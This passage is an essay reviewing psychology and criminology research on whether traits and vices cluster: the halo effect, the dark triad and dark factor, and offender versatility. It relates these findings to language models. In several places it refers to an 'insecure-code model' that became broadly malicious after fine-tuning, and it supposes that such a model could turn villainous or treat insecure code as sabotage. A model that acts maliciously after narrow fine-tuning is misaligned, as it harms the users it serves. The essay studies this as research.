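According to Schimmack, a 2006 study by Colin DeYoung showed that the general factor exists in each individual's ratings but not in what different raters agree on. In 2009, Anusic and colleagues, including Schimmack, reported the same result for several more data sets, using a model with a separate term for the rater's overall favourable impression. A 2012 meta-analysis by Chang, Connelly and Geeza also concluded that ratings by others do not support the general factor. The correlations within Stability and within Plasticity did hold up across raters in DeYoung's data, but Anusic's team had trouble finding Stability in some of theirs.

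In the online sample from Schimmack's 2019 analysis, the five trait scores had an average correlation of .17, and each correlated between .36 and .41 with an "evaluative bias" factor, ignoring sign. Multiplying these values in pairs gives the correlations that the factor alone would produce, which average about .15. If the factor is bias, that leaves almost nothing for a real connection between the traits. However, these people rated only themselves, and a real general factor of the same size would produce the same numbers. Evidence that the factor is bias therefore has to come from the studies with several raters.

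Van der Linden, Dunkel and Wu think the design of those studies prevents them from finding agreement between raters on the general factor. In theory, the general factor is expressed through the five traits, so a model that first accounts for raters' agreement on each trait has already removed their agreement on the general factor. They prefer to calculate a general score from each rater's answers and correlate the two scores directly. They report that studies using this method find substantial overlap.

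Whether this supports a general factor depends on how closely the raters' general scores agree. Suppose again that two raters agree at .40 on each trait, and that the traits correlate at .20 within each rater's answers. If the correlations of .20 are entirely bias, the raters' general scores will still correlate at .22, because the raters agree about each trait separately. If the correlations of .20 are entirely real, the general scores will correlate at .67. Only a correlation well above .22 is therefore evidence for a general factor.

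Averaging over many raters also reduces the influence of each one. *On the psychometric properties and genomic etiology of the general factor* describes ratings by several observers who watched the same people in the same setting. A broad dimension still appeared in the averages, so individual raters' biases are probably not the whole explanation, although observers of the same scene may share a first impression.

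The two sides disagree less than the tone of their debate suggests. Revelle and Wilt agree that Big Five scores correlate and that there are probably two or three broad factors above them. Van der Linden and colleagues agree that one score cannot replace the five, and that plenty of people are friendly but a bit lazy. They also accept that rewording questions to make the answers less flattering shrinks the general factor, but say it never disappears. Park, Wiernik and colleagues found that the correlations depend mainly on who does the rating and which questionnaire they use, so it is hard to give a single figure for how closely the Big Five are related.

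The argument also extends to mental illness, where some researchers propose a general factor behind many different disorders. A twin study, *The etiological relationship between the general factors of psychopathology and personality*, treats the general factor of personality as one of several models with some support. Revelle (2024), in *The seductive beauty of latent variable models*, complains that psychologists keep treating general factors of every kind as real without checking whether they are useful.

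### Is it a moral factor?

Rushton and Irwing described high scorers as having a "good" personality, but much of the score has little to do with morality. Calmness, sociability and imagination are pleasant traits, yet a person can have all three and steal from their employer. A shy, anxious, conventional person who never cheats anyone will lose points on three of the five traits.

Agreeableness is the trait closest to what most people mean by goodness, but it is not central to the general factor. In Musek's 2007 study, neuroticism, extraversion and conscientiousness had the strongest links to the general factor, while agreeableness and openness had much weaker ones. Revelle and Wilt point out that in one older questionnaire that Rushton and Irwing analysed, a factor for emotional health correlated .99 with the general factor, while the other two broad factors correlated .18 and .24, so the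 "general" factor there was simply emotional health. The dimension in the averaged observer ratings looks similar. It runs from people whom observers found fearful, anxious and self-pitying to people with social poise. Ratings of hostility also correlated with the anxious end, but less strongly than ratings of fear did.

Supporters of the general factor do not interpret it in especially moral terms. One interpretation is social effectiveness, which a confidence trickster also needs. Dunkel, van der Linden and colleagues (2021), in *The General Factor of Personality as Ego-Resiliency*, revive an older suggestion that the factor is resilience, the capacity to adapt to changing circumstances, which is equally useful to good and bad people. The factor's link with delinquency suggests that it has some bearing on conduct, but the Big Five have no separate trait for honesty. A rival model called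 HEXACO adds one, Honesty-Humility, and its developers, Michael Ashton and Kibeom Lee, deny that any real factor exists above their six traits.

If a general factor also linked a language model's traits, training the model to be cruel should make it more nervous, less organised and less talkative. This is a rather odd prediction, because the villains of fiction, whom the insecure-code model seemed to resemble, are often calm, well organised and talkative.

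## How much of the correlation between traits comes from the rater?

The general factor of personality shrinks when researchers compare two people's ratings of the same person, so some of it probably comes from the raters. Psychologists have suspected for more than a century that raters add correlations of their own.

### The halo effect

In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike examined US Army ratings, including one rater's scores for 137 aviation cadets. According to *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early manual on hiring, that rater's scores for intelligence correlated .58 with leadership, .64 with character and .51 with physique. Intelligent men may be slightly fitter than others, but .51 is implausibly high. Eight judges also rated the cadets on general ability as officers and on flying, a highly specialised skill, and these ratings correlated .67 on average. Thorndike thought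 that raters could not keep their overall opinion of a man out of their scores for his separate qualities, and named this the halo effect.

Correlations like these cannot prove the point. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) observe in *The Halo Effect* that pleasant people might really be better looking. Differences in taste could also produce the pattern. A football player may admire hearty manners and brawn, while a drama student admires wit and a lean face. If hearty men tend to be brawny and witty men lean, both students will rate the men they like as good-looking, even though neither judgment has influenced the other.

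Nisbett and Wilson therefore ran an experiment in which the person being rated stayed the same. They showed 118 University of Michigan students one of two seven-minute interviews with a psychology instructor, a Belgian with a fairly strong accent. Half saw an interview in which he was warm and said he encouraged discussion and found it stimulating. The other half saw one in which he was cold and said he allowed little discussion and set weekly quizzes because he didn't trust students to do the reading.

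The students' average liking for him was 5.48 on an eight-point scale in the warm version and 3.18 in the cold one. Most students who saw the warm version found his looks and mannerisms appealing, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. The warm group split about evenly on his accent, but the great majority of the cold group found it irritating. These differences correspond to correlations of about .40 between his manner and the students' ratings of his looks, .35 for his mannerisms and .33 for his accent. The average correlation among the Big Five in Schimmack's online sample was only .17. But the two interviews were deliberately extreme, so everyday halo effects are probably weaker.

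The instructor might have smiled more in the warm version. To check, Nisbett and Wilson showed the interviews without sound to another 34 students, whose ratings of his looks and mannerisms hardly differed between the two versions. Without sound, this test couldn't rule out that he softened his accent in the warm version.

Most of the students denied that their liking for the instructor had affected their other ratings. Those who saw the cold version thought the reverse, that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less. Asking raters whether they are biased therefore seems to be a poor way to check for bias.

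### Beliefs about which traits go together

A halo pushes every rating of a person in the same direction. People also believe that specific traits go together, for example that talkative people are adventurous, or that tidy people are punctual. Psychologists call a set of such beliefs an implicit personality theory.

In 1966 the psychologists Passini and Norman asked students to rate one another on 20 scales after less than fifteen minutes in the same room, with no chance to talk. The students had to imagine what the others were like, yet their ratings produced five factors much like those Norman had found among people who knew each other well. A halo effect alone would have produced one factor, so the students must have relied on beliefs about particular traits or on the meanings of the words.

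Friends' ratings may still be more informative than strangers' ratings. If the strangers were right about which traits go together, their guesses would produce the same factors as ratings based on knowing the person. The scales within each factor were also close in meaning (talkative and sociable, for instance), so the result provides little evidence about whether honest people are kind.

Comparing two raters removes bias that only one rater has, but not bias that both share. Suppose Ann and her brother both see that a neighbour is calm, and both believe that calm people are kind. Ann's rating of the neighbour's calmness will then predict her brother's rating of the neighbour's kindness, even if calmness and kindness are unrelated.

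An early study at a boys' summer camp suggests that raters share such inferences. In 1931, Theodore Newcomb compared several observers' ratings of the boys, as Romer and Revelle describe in *Personality Traits* (1984). The observers agreed at .71 about behaviour that many of them had seen, such as lying around, and at .64 about behaviour that at most one of them had seen, such as making one's bed. Newcomb took this as a reason to distrust all the ratings. Romer and Revelle reply that inferring unseen behaviour from similar observed behaviour is rational as long as people are fairly consistent. Newcomb had no data on whether the observers' guesses about unseen behaviour were right.

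### The systematic distortion hypothesis

The anthropologists Richard Shweder and Roy D'Andrade went further, arguing that trait bundles exist largely in the minds of observers. They compared three matrices, or tables of numbers, each with an entry for every pair of behaviours:

- *Behaviour*: how far the two behaviours correlate in records that observers make on the spot.
- *Memory*: how far they correlate when observers rate the same people later.
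- *Meaning*: how similar people judge the words for the two behaviours to be.

At Newcomb's camp, outgoing behaviours correlated much more strongly in later ratings than in the records. For 30 boys, the correlation between loudly expressing delight or disapproval and talking a lot at the table was .08 in the records and .92 in the ratings. Across five outgoing behaviours, the average correlation was .16 in the records and .76 in the ratings.

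Shweder and D'Andrade then correlated the matrices' corresponding entries. Over seven studies, the average correlation was .75 between memory and meaning, but only .26 between behaviour and meaning and about .25 between behaviour and memory.

Shweder and D'Andrade concluded that observers cannot remember which behaviours actually went together, so they assume that behaviours that seem alike did. In Shweder's words, the ordinary person "confuses propositions about likeness with propositions about co-occurrence likelihood". He compared this to folk medicine in which the cure resembles the disease. Both disputed the belief that differences between people are organised into traits, but they did not deny that people differ in stable ways.

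### Were the records any good?

The argument depends on the records of behaviour, because the ratings look distorted only when compared with them. Block, Weiss and Thorne objected in 1979 that simple counts of acts cannot capture complex psychological concepts, and that how researchers define a behaviour affects what it correlates with. Shweder and D'Andrade answered that this was true but irrelevant, because they were not designing a personality test and needed something simple and countable to compare with memory.

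That is a fair answer only if the counts correctly show which behaviours go together. Romer and Revelle argued that they might not, because observers usually recorded each act only under the label that fitted it best. If Rick is self-confident at a meeting, an observer may record the act as dominant. The act also suggests extraversion, but Rick's extraversion score stays at zero.

Single-label records have a large effect on the correlations. If eight people each consistently show a different one of eight traits, anyone who scores 1 on a trait scores 0 on the other seven, so every pair of traits correlates at −1/7, or −.14. In the standard model of social traits that Romer and Revelle used, dominance and extraversion correlate at .71. Single-label records would hide this correlation completely, even if the observers never made a mistake.

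To test the idea, Romer and Revelle gave eight graduate students 32 one-sentence descriptions of eight imaginary men. Four chose the best label for each description, and the other four rated each description on all eight traits. All the students then rated the men from memory. The table gives the average match between matrices, with Shweder and D'Andrade's figures for comparison.

| | Memory and meaning | Behaviour and meaning | Behaviour and memory |
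|---|---|---|---|
| Seven earlier studies | .75 | .26 | .25 |
| One label per description | .67 | .40 | .45 |
| Ratings on all eight traits | .63 | .71 | .91 |

Single labels reproduced the pattern that Shweder and D'Andrade had treated as evidence of distortion, and full ratings removed it. However, the students read sentences built from trait adjectives instead of watching people behave, so the meanings of the words were in the material from the start. The experiment shows that the recording method can produce the pattern, but not that it did so in the earlier studies.

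*Retrospective estimates of act frequencies* (Borkenau and Ostendorf, 1987) tested the same idea on real behaviour. The researchers filmed eight groups of six men discussing controversial topics. Five judges watched each discussion and then estimated how often each man had behaved in each of 16 ways. Four other judges coded every act as they saw it. Two of them chose a single category for each act, and two rated how well it fitted each of the 16. The ratings agreed much better than the single-category codes with the estimates from memory. Borkenau and Ostendorf concluded that the categories overlap, and that memory had not invented the connections between them.

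*Untersuchungen zur faktoriellen Struktur retrospektiv geschätzter und on-line kodierter Verhaltensfrequenzen* (1987) found the opposite. It used the same coding methods on films of eight discussion groups, but compared the factors in each set of data instead of the individual correlations. The factors from the single-category records were closest to those from the estimates made from memory. The case for overlap therefore depends partly on how researchers measure the match.

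Overlap is also a better defense of personality ratings than it is evidence that virtues come bundled. When one remark counts as both praise and encouragement, the two will correlate because they are partly the same thing. But the claim that someone who cheats customers is also more likely to lie at home is about separate acts on separate occasions, so counting one act under two headings can't support it.

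### Do similar words reflect real connections?

Word similarity may come from experience, though Shweder and D'Andrade treated it as a source of error. Perhaps "friendly" and "helpful" seem similar partly because friendly people usually help. Accurate ratings would then match word similarity too, so a match of .75 would not be a sign of distortion.

One way to test this is to ask people for their beliefs about traits and compare the answers with behaviour. In *Fact and fiction in implicit personality theory*, Borkenau and Ostendorf (1987) had judges estimate how likely a person who behaves in one of the 16 ways is to behave in another. The judges' beliefs accurately reflected the correlations in both the on-the-spot records and the estimates from memory. This is good evidence against the idea that implicit personality theories are mostly fiction, but the behaviours studied were all things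 people do openly in a discussion. Beliefs about theft or private cruelty, which observers seldom see, could be much less accurate.

The judges did make one systematic mistake, which was to give too little weight to how common each behaviour was. Someone who knows that saboteurs plant security holes would still be wrong to suspect sabotage whenever they find one, because careless programmers are far more common.

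Later work suggests that distortion depends on how much raters have to remember, and perhaps on the kind of word used in the ratings. Riemann and Angleitner (1993), in *Inferring interpersonal traits from behavior*, described six fictitious people by their acts. Participants' ratings closely followed what a person had done when they rated one person straight away, but followed the connections between trait concepts when they had to keep several people in mind. Semin and Greenslade, in *Differential Contributions of Linguistic Factors to Memory-Based Ratings*, argue that similarity of meaning affects ratings on trait adjectives but not on verbs that describe behaviour.

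Shweder and D'Andrade were probably right that raters add structure, and wrong to infer from single-label counts that there was so little structure before raters added any. The rater's share of the correlation isn't fixed. It should be small when someone judges one person's conduct immediately, and larger when someone uses adjectives to sum up many people from memory.

### What a model would learn from biased raters

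Psychologists treat a rater's contribution as error because they want to know about the person being rated. Pretraining, however, teaches a language model to predict what people write, whether or not it is true.

If untidy people are as honest as anyone but writers usually portray them as liars, a model would predict those writers' stories better by associating untidiness with lying. Training would therefore favour that false association. If two traits correlate at .10 in people's conduct but at .50 in what people write about each other, the model may learn a correlation closer to .50.

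A model can learn to predict how trustworthy someone looks without learning whether that person is trustworthy. Dewey's online psychology textbook describes an example simpler than a language model, a neural network that researchers trained on people's first impressions of faces. It used 65 attributes, such as how open the mouth is, to reproduce judgments of approachability (how trustworthy a face looks), attractiveness and dominance. The researchers then used it to generate cartoon faces, and people saw the intended traits in them.

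Evidence that human virtues are only loosely connected therefore suggests the same about a model's traits only if models learn how traits actually correlate, rather than what people believe about them. Much of the writing that describes character is also the kind most prone to distortion, because biographers and gossips sum people up from memory and novelists have no real behavior to check their characters against.

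But language models are trained on more than character sketches. Their training data also includes court records, diaries and arguments on internet forums, which contain a good deal of what people actually did and said. To predict these texts well, a model has to learn some of the real correlations between traits. Where popular beliefs are accurate, as they were for Borkenau and Ostendorf's discussion groups, a model would learn the same correlations from the beliefs as from the facts.

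The judges ignored how common each behaviour is, and this could matter for the insecure-code model. If writers infer wickedness from suspicious acts as readily as those judges did, a model trained on their writing might treat insecure code as a sign of sabotage rather than ignorance.

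## Do callous, vain and manipulative traits share a common core?

The general factor of personality has little to do with morality. Some psychologists have looked instead for a narrower core that links callousness, vanity and manipulativeness. If it exists, it would be the closest parallel in human data to the broadly malicious behavior of the insecure-code model. Researchers have already fine-tuned language models on the questionnaires that measure these traits.

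### The dark triad

Most of this research concerns three traits known as the dark triad. Psychologists measure them as matters of degree in students and other ordinary people, most of whom have no disorder. One common questionnaire, the Short Dark Triad, has nine statements for each trait, and people rate how strongly they agree. These examples come from *Validation of Two Short Personality Inventories Using Self-Descriptions in Natural Language*:

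- Narcissism, a sense of superiority and entitlement ("People see me as a natural leader")
- Machiavellianism, a manipulative and strategic attitude to other people ("Most people can be manipulated")
- Psychopathy, callousness and a lack of empathy ("Payback needs to be quick and nasty")

Some psychologists had suggested that in ordinary people the three traits were really one. Paulhus and Williams tested this in *The Dark Triad of personality* (2002) by giving 245 psychology students a separate questionnaire for each trait. All three correlations were positive, ranging from .25 to .50, and the highest was between narcissism and psychopathy. Random error in questionnaires makes correlations look weaker than they are. Dividing the .50 by the square root of the product of the two questionnaires' reliabilities corrects for this and gives .50/√(.84 × .79) = .61. If narcissism and psychopathy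 were the same trait, the corrected figure would be close to 1.

Low agreeableness was the only Big Five trait that all three shared. The more psychopathic students were also less conscientious, but calmer, more extraverted and more open than average. A plain sum of their Big Five scores would put them slightly on the desirable side, so what the dark traits have in common isn't the low end of the general factor of personality.

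*The Malevolent Side of Human Nature* (Muris, Merckelbach and colleagues, 2017) pooled later studies and found that the three traits were substantially correlated, but the strength of the correlations varies a good deal between samples. Machiavellianism and psychopathy correlated at .52 in the sample that completed the Short Dark Triad and at .55 in *Self-Reports of Past Malevolent Behavior and Narcissism as Predictors of Malevolent Creativity*. Narcissism and psychopathy correlated at .39 and .23 in the same two samples, and at only .05 in *Dark Triad and Interpersonal Forgiveness*.

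The Short Dark Triad study also derived a score for each trait from the words people used to describe themselves. These scores correlated weakly with the questionnaire scores (.19 to .35), but the word-based scores for Machiavellianism and psychopathy correlated with each other at .58, close to the .52 from the questionnaires. A system that learned only from text could therefore learn a similar link between the two traits.

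### Are there really three traits?

That link may be strong because the two questionnaires measure nearly the same thing. *The Latent Structure of the Dark Triad* (Persson, 2019) reports that experts rated the typical Machiavellian as deliberate (3.78 for deliberation and 2.08 for impulsiveness, on a scale from 1 to 5) and the typical psychopath as impulsive (1.60 and 4.53). But people who score high on Machiavellianism questionnaires are rather impulsive too.

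Vize and colleagues compared Machiavellianism, psychopathy and narcissism by what else each trait correlates with. The similarity between the profiles of Machiavellianism and psychopathy was .86, while narcissism's similarity to them was only .57 and .60. The researchers concluded that decades of research on Machiavellianism may really have been about psychopathy.

Persson agrees, and found that a model with two traits explained answers to the Short Dark Triad about as well as one with three. The Machiavellianism statements are also milder, so more people agree with them, just as more pupils get the easy questions right on a test of a single skill. This could explain some apparent differences between the traits. In later work, for example, Paulhus and Williams reported that psychopathy predicted antisocial behaviour but Machiavellianism did not. Persson's argument about the questionnaires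 is persuasive, but it doesn't rule out patient schemers whom the questionnaires miss.

If Persson is right, the strongest correlation in the triad, between Machiavellianism and psychopathy, is poor evidence that people with one vice tend to have another. Narcissism is a better test because it is more clearly a different trait, and it correlates less strongly with the other two.

Narcissism fits less well partly because it has two sides, one grandiose and admiration-seeking, the other exploitative and aggressive. The Short Dark Triad mostly measures the first, and people can see themselves as natural leaders without harming anyone. In *The Dark Cube*, narcissism correlated at .46 with extraversion and did not correlate significantly with agreeableness, while Machiavellianism and psychopathy correlated with agreeableness at −.43 and −.51. Narcissists also seem to share other people's feelings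 almost as much as anyone else does. *Cold hearts and dark minds*, a meta-analysis, reports correlations with this kind of empathy of −.13 for narcissism, −.29 for Machiavellianism and −.35 for psychopathy.

### The dark factor

In 2018 Morten Moshagen, Benjamin Hilbig and Ingo Zettler proposed that all malevolent traits express one disposition, the dark factor of personality, or D. A person high in D pursues their own benefit at other people's expense. They may overlook the harm, accept it or enjoy it, and they hold beliefs that justify it, for example that victims usually bring mistreatment on themselves. In the University of Copenhagen's *Psychologists define 'the dark core of personality'*, Zettler compares D to general intelligence, which shows up in many different tests.

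Their statistical method, a bifactor model, treats each answer as the sum of a part due to D, a part due to the particular trait the question is about, and random error. If someone agrees that they can be mean to others, the answer counts partly towards D and partly towards psychopathy. The parts must be unrelated, so D represents whatever the questions about all the traits have in common, and each particular trait represents only what its own questions share beyond that, which is usually little.

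In one study from *Theoretical and empirical dissociations between the Dark Factor of Personality*, Horsten, Moshagen and colleagues (2021) tested how well D, the Dark Factor, predicted each of nine malevolent or self-serving traits. The data came from 1,261 people in Germany who answered questionnaires on the traits in 2014, 470 of whom did so again nearly four years later. When predicting each trait, the researchers left that trait's own questions out of D so that the same answers didn't count toward both scores.

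They compared D with low Honesty-Humility, the HEXACO model's extra trait. People low in Honesty-Humility flatter others to get favours, will cheat or steal for gain, and think they deserve more than other people. The table shows the correlations, after correction for random error:

| Trait in 2018 | D in 2014 | Low Honesty-Humility in 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | .76 | .64 |
| Moral disengagement (excusing one's own wrongdoing) | .69 | .54 |
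| Machiavellianism | .68 | .57 |
| Spitefulness | .66 | .48 |
| Egoism | .56 | .39 |
| Sadism | .53 | .45 |
| Psychological entitlement | .52 | .52 |
| Narcissism (the grandiose side) | .37 | .50 |
| Self-interest | .30 | .43 |

These are high correlations over four years, and much higher than those among the Big Five. D correlated least with grandiose narcissism and self-interest, whose questions involve little harm to anyone else (one self-interest item is about looking forward to praise). This fits the theory that D is about gaining at others' expense. But it also suggests that the other correlations may be high partly because the questionnaires on egoism, spite, sadism and psychopathy ask similar questions about hurting or exploiting people.

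### Is D more than dishonesty?

D and low Honesty-Humility share about 66% of their variance across the four studies in the paper (a correlation of about .81). For the dark triad alone, Gordon Hodson and colleagues put the overlap between its common core and low Honesty-Humility as high as 90%. Horsten and colleagues reply that two things can be strongly correlated and still be distinct, as men's foot length and body weight are despite correlating at .82.

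They argue that D also covers cruelty for its own sake. Someone low in Honesty-Humility will cheat a colleague to get a bonus, but someone high in D might give up part of the bonus to see the colleague lose more. On average, adding D to low Honesty-Humility explained another 14% of the variation in the nine traits when they were measured four years later, while adding low Honesty-Humility to D explained another 7%. In a second study, low Honesty-Humility predicted the wish for status and admiration better than D did (.74 against .58).

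D's three inventors helped write the paper, and seven of the nine comparisons involve traits they regard as good examples of D. Even so, the results support the modest claim that D is mostly dishonesty and greed, with some cruelty and self-justification.

Low agreeableness, which in the HEXACO model means being quarrelsome, ill-tempered and vengeful, explains less of D. The two correlate at .45, so they share only about a fifth of their variance, and many bad-tempered people are honest.

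### People who admit to being bad

All the figures in the table come from self-reports, which could bias the correlations in either direction. People frank enough to admit that hurting others would be exciting may admit to more of everything, which would make even unrelated dark traits correlate. But if the most deceitful people deny all their faults, their answers will look like those of decent people, and a real core will seem weaker than it is. Muris and colleagues recommend also asking people who know the participants.

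Researchers can also watch what people do. In their second study, Horsten and colleagues had 313 people divide points between themselves and a stranger in nine tasks designed to measure spite. In some tasks, people had to give up their own points to reduce the stranger's. One randomly chosen decision was paid out in real money, at €5 per hundred points. D, measured about three weeks earlier, correlated with spiteful choices at only .13, and low Honesty-Humility at .19. The difference was not significant, and the best single estimate for both was .16.

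Self-reported spitefulness, by contrast, correlated at .66 with D even after four years. One money game with a stranger is a narrow test and may miss grudges against people one knows. But the gap is large enough to suggest that questionnaires on dark traits correlate with one another much more strongly than they predict dark behaviour.

### Is there a light side?

If D is one end of a dimension, kind and honest people should be at the other. *The Light vs. Dark Triad of Personality* (Kaufman, Yaden and colleagues, 2019) introduced a questionnaire for three benevolent traits, together called the light triad: faith in humanity (believing that people are basically good), humanism (valuing each person's dignity and worth) and Kantianism (treating people as ends in themselves, not merely as tools). In four samples with 1,518 people in total, life satisfaction correlated positively with light scores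 and negatively with dark scores.

Coaching at Work's *Light triad personalities have better life quality* (2019) reports a modest negative correlation between light and dark triad scores. If the two triads were exact opposites, the correlation would be close to −1 after correction for random error. Even at −.50, a third of people above average on the dark triad would also be above average on the light one. Kaufman and colleagues conclude that the light triad is more than the absence of the dark one.

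That is probably right, but it does not show that good and bad are separate dimensions in general, because the two questionnaires measure different things. Faith in humanity is an opinion about other people, and someone can hold it or lack it whether or not they are honest themselves. Honesty-Humility, by contrast, is a single scale with fair and sincere people at one end and deceitful people at the other, and D correlates with it at −.80 or stronger.

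Whether a virtue is the opposite of D seems to depend on the virtue. Honesty is largely a matter of not lying or cheating, so it is bound to be close to the opposite of D. Benevolence requires more than doing no harm, and many people are neither cruel nor especially kind. If a language model's traits had the same structure, training away its malice would make it more honest but might do much less to make it care about others.

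### What one dark trait says about a person

Suppose all we know about a man is that he scores two standard deviations above average in psychopathy. If psychopathy and narcissism correlate at .50, the top of the range that Paulhus and Williams found, the best guess is that he scores one standard deviation above average in narcissism. The chance that he is more narcissistic than average is about 88%, but the chance that he is at least as extreme in narcissism as in psychopathy is only about one in eight, compared with one in 44 for people in general. At a correlation of .25, his chances fall to about 70% and one in 16.

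It is therefore reasonable to expect a callous person to be somewhat vain, but not to assume that he is as vain and manipulative as he is callous. Similarly, if a language model had learned these correlations accurately and fine-tuning made it two standard deviations more callous, it should become only half to one standard deviation more vain.

According to Zettler, high D may show up mostly as narcissism in one person and mostly as psychopathy in another, so two people with the same score can behave badly in quite different ways.

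## Do people who commit one kind of crime commit other kinds?

Questionnaires on dark traits predict behaviour only weakly, so a long record of someone's conduct is a stronger test of whether vices occur together. Criminologists have many such records, from arrest and conviction histories to surveys in which people report their own offences. Most criminologists have concluded that repeat offenders are generalists who steal, fight and sell drugs as opportunities arise.

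### The case for the generalist

Malcolm Klein called this pattern "cafeteria-style delinquency" because young offenders seem to take a little of everything on offer. His 1984 review, *Offence Specialisation and Versatility Among Juveniles*, covered 33 studies. Of these, 21 strongly supported versatility, 8 were ambiguous, and only 4 found clear groups of offences.

Michael Gottfredson and Travis Hirschi built a theory on such findings in their 1990 book *A General Theory of Crime*. They argued that most crimes take little skill or planning and bring a quick reward at the risk of bad consequences later, and that people with low self-control give in to that kind of temptation. In their theory, self-control depends mainly on upbringing, and differences between people change little after childhood. They predicted that people with low self-control would commit many kinds of crime, and would also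 smoke, drink too much and have more accidents.

The psychologist Richard Jessor had already proposed a problem-behaviour syndrome in adolescents. In 1985 he and John Donovan reported that a single factor could account for the correlations among problem drinking, marijuana use, delinquency and early sexual intercourse. Jessor interpreted the factor as unconventionality, a weak attachment to the values of conventional society. This differs somewhat from poor self-control, since a person can reject conventional values and still be disciplined.

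Studies that follow people for decades mostly agree with Klein. *Patterns and correlates of offender versatility and specialization across a 23-year span* used official records and self-reports to follow 206 at-risk men into their early thirties, and found that versatility was the main pattern. *Criminal Career Patterns* (Piquero, Hawkins and colleagues, 2013) describes a study of more than 400 London men up to the age of 40, in which the best predictor of a conviction for violence was the total number of convictions. Chance alone would produce that result. If any offender's conviction has a one in ten chance of being for violence, a man with two convictions has a 19% chance of at least one for violence, and a man with ten has a 65% chance.

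### Measuring variety

The diversity index is the probability that two offences drawn at random from a person's record, replacing the first before drawing the second, are of different types. It equals 1 − Σp², where p is each type's share of the record. For someone with five thefts, three assaults and two drug offences, it is 1 − (.25 + .09 + .04) = .62. The maximum for three types is .67, so this person is almost as versatile as someone with three types of offence can be.

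The forward specialisation coefficient, which David Farrington introduced in 1986, measures how often offenders repeat the same type of offence. It is 0 when they repeat no more often than chance predicts and 1 when they always repeat. The formula is (O − E)/(N − E), where N is the number of offences of a given type that are followed by another offence of any type, O is the number followed by an offence of the same type, and E is the number of repeats expected by chance. If 100 thefts are each followed by another offence, and 50 of those next offences are thefts when chance predicts 40, the coefficient is 10/60, or .17.

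*A New Method for Studying the Extent, Stability, and Predictors* (Osgood and Schreck, 2007) describes flaws in both measures. The diversity index ignores how common each crime is. Suppose half of all offences are burglaries and 5% are rapes. A man whose record is half burglaries is typical and one whose record is half rapes is a specialist, but both can have the same score. The forward coefficient compares only consecutive offences, so it counts the repeated robbery in "robbery, robbery, burglary" but not in "robbery, burglary, robbery". It also describes groups rather than individuals.

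### Less variety than chance predicts

*Court Careers of Juvenile Offenders* (Snyder, 1988) uses one of the largest sets of records, covering 69,504 young people who went through juvenile courts in Utah and the Phoenix area. It sorts their court referrals into serious violence, property crime, other delinquency and status offences (acts such as truancy that are illegal only for minors). From the first referral to the second, Snyder's figures give forward coefficients of .08 for violence, .13 for property crime, .10 for other delinquency and .24 for status offences.

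These values are low, but among young people who returned to court, those first referred for serious violence were more than four times as likely as average to have serious violence as their next referral (9.6%, compared with 2.2% of the whole group).

None of the 11,374 young people with four or more referrals had a purely violent record, but this is weak evidence of versatility, because serious violence was so rare that chance would almost never produce four such referrals in a row. The number of fully mixed records is a better test. Records containing all four categories were only about 60% as common as they would have been if each referral were independent of the others, so these young people did specialise to some extent.

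The share of specialists also depends heavily on how many offences a person must have to be counted. In Snyder's data, 23% of those with two or more referrals stayed within one category, but only 5% of those with four or more did. This may be why Statistics Canada's *Specialization and versatility in offending* classified 35% of repeat offenders born in 1987 and 43% of those born in 1990 as specialised.

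Other large studies also found some specialisation. Farrington, Snyder and Terrence Finnegan found it in 1988, and Osgood and Schreck note that among juveniles it has appeared mainly in property and status offences. *Elaboration on Specialization in Crime* (2013) followed 3,652 high-risk young people through 54,175 arrests over 20 years and found generally moderate forward specialisation coefficients.

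### Specialists for a season

A man who sells drugs for a year, then burgles houses for a year, then commits fraud for a year has a diversity index of 0 in each year. If he commits the same number of offences each year, his index for the three years combined is .67. A researcher who looks only at the three-year total will call him a generalist.

Sullivan, McGloin and colleagues (2006), in *Rethinking the "Norm" of Offender Generality*, tested this idea on 658 male prisoners in Nebraska, using month-by-month accounts of the two to three years before their arrest. They found significant specialisation over short periods, but short periods can exaggerate it because they contain few offences. Someone who picks among three crimes at random and commits two offences will average only .33 on the index, so a low score is evidence of specialisation only if it is lower than chance would produce. The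 result does fit a later study by the same group, *Aggregating to Versatility?* (McGloin, Sullivan and Piquero, 2009), which found modest support for the idea that offenders favour certain crimes for a while and then move on as their circumstances change.

### A lasting preference for violence

Some preferences for one kind of crime last longer. Osgood and Schreck used a statistical model that scores each person on both a general tendency to offend, which raises the odds of every offence, and a leaning towards violence, which raises the odds of violent offences and lowers the odds of the rest. The model also adjusts for how common each offence is.

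They applied it to what teenagers in three studies reported about themselves. Among 7,190 American high-school seniors, a leaning towards violence one standard deviation stronger multiplied the odds of violent offences, relative to other offences, by about 7.9. Among 12-year-old boys in Montreal, it multiplied them by 4, and the leaning was about as stable over five years as the general tendency to offend (correlations of .39 and .38). In the third study, the leaning was less stable than the general tendency over one year (.43 against .64). According to *Do Offenders Specialize?*, several later studies using this method also found specialisation in violence among adolescents.

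This evidence is compatible with a strong general tendency. If half the questions are about violence, a person's tendency towards violence is the general score plus half the leaning, and their tendency towards other offences is the general score minus half the leaning. Among the seniors, both scores had a variance of about 4.25 and were nearly uncorrelated. The two tendencies therefore correlate at about

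(4.25 − 1.06)/(4.25 + 1.06) = .60,

where 1.06 is a quarter of 4.25. The same calculation gives between .70 and .77 for the other two studies.

These correlations are much higher than is typical among the Big Five, but they describe whole populations of teenagers, including the many who commit few offences or none. A teenager who steals is much more likely than average to get into fights, but among teenagers who offend a lot, some mostly steal and others mostly fight.

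### Sexual and white-collar crime

Among adults, people mainly think of sex offenders and white-collar criminals as specialists. Piquero and colleagues think the belief that sex offenders specialise is mistaken. Heiler, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *A large-scale empirical investigation of specialization in criminal career*, found otherwise in six years of police charges from a small central European country. They grouped crimes into 21 clusters based on which ones the same people committed. Of about 64,000 people with at least five charges, 17% stayed within one cluster.

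They also calculated how much likelier than average a person charged with one kind of crime was to face the same kind of charge next. Multiplying that ratio by the cluster's share of all crimes gives a rough estimate of how often people repeated the same kind, assuming that repeat offenders commit roughly the same mix of crimes as everyone else:

| Cluster | Share of all crimes | Times likelier than average to be next | Rough chance that the next charge is the same kind |
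|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crime | 4.9% | 5.7 | 28% |
| Theft and other street crime | 27% | 2.5 | 66% |
| Fraud, forgery and other economic crime | 16% | 5.4 | 86% |
| Sexual crime | 2.5% | 19 | 48% |
| Corruption | 0.24% | 320 | 78% |
| Computer crime | 0.15% | 194 | 28% |

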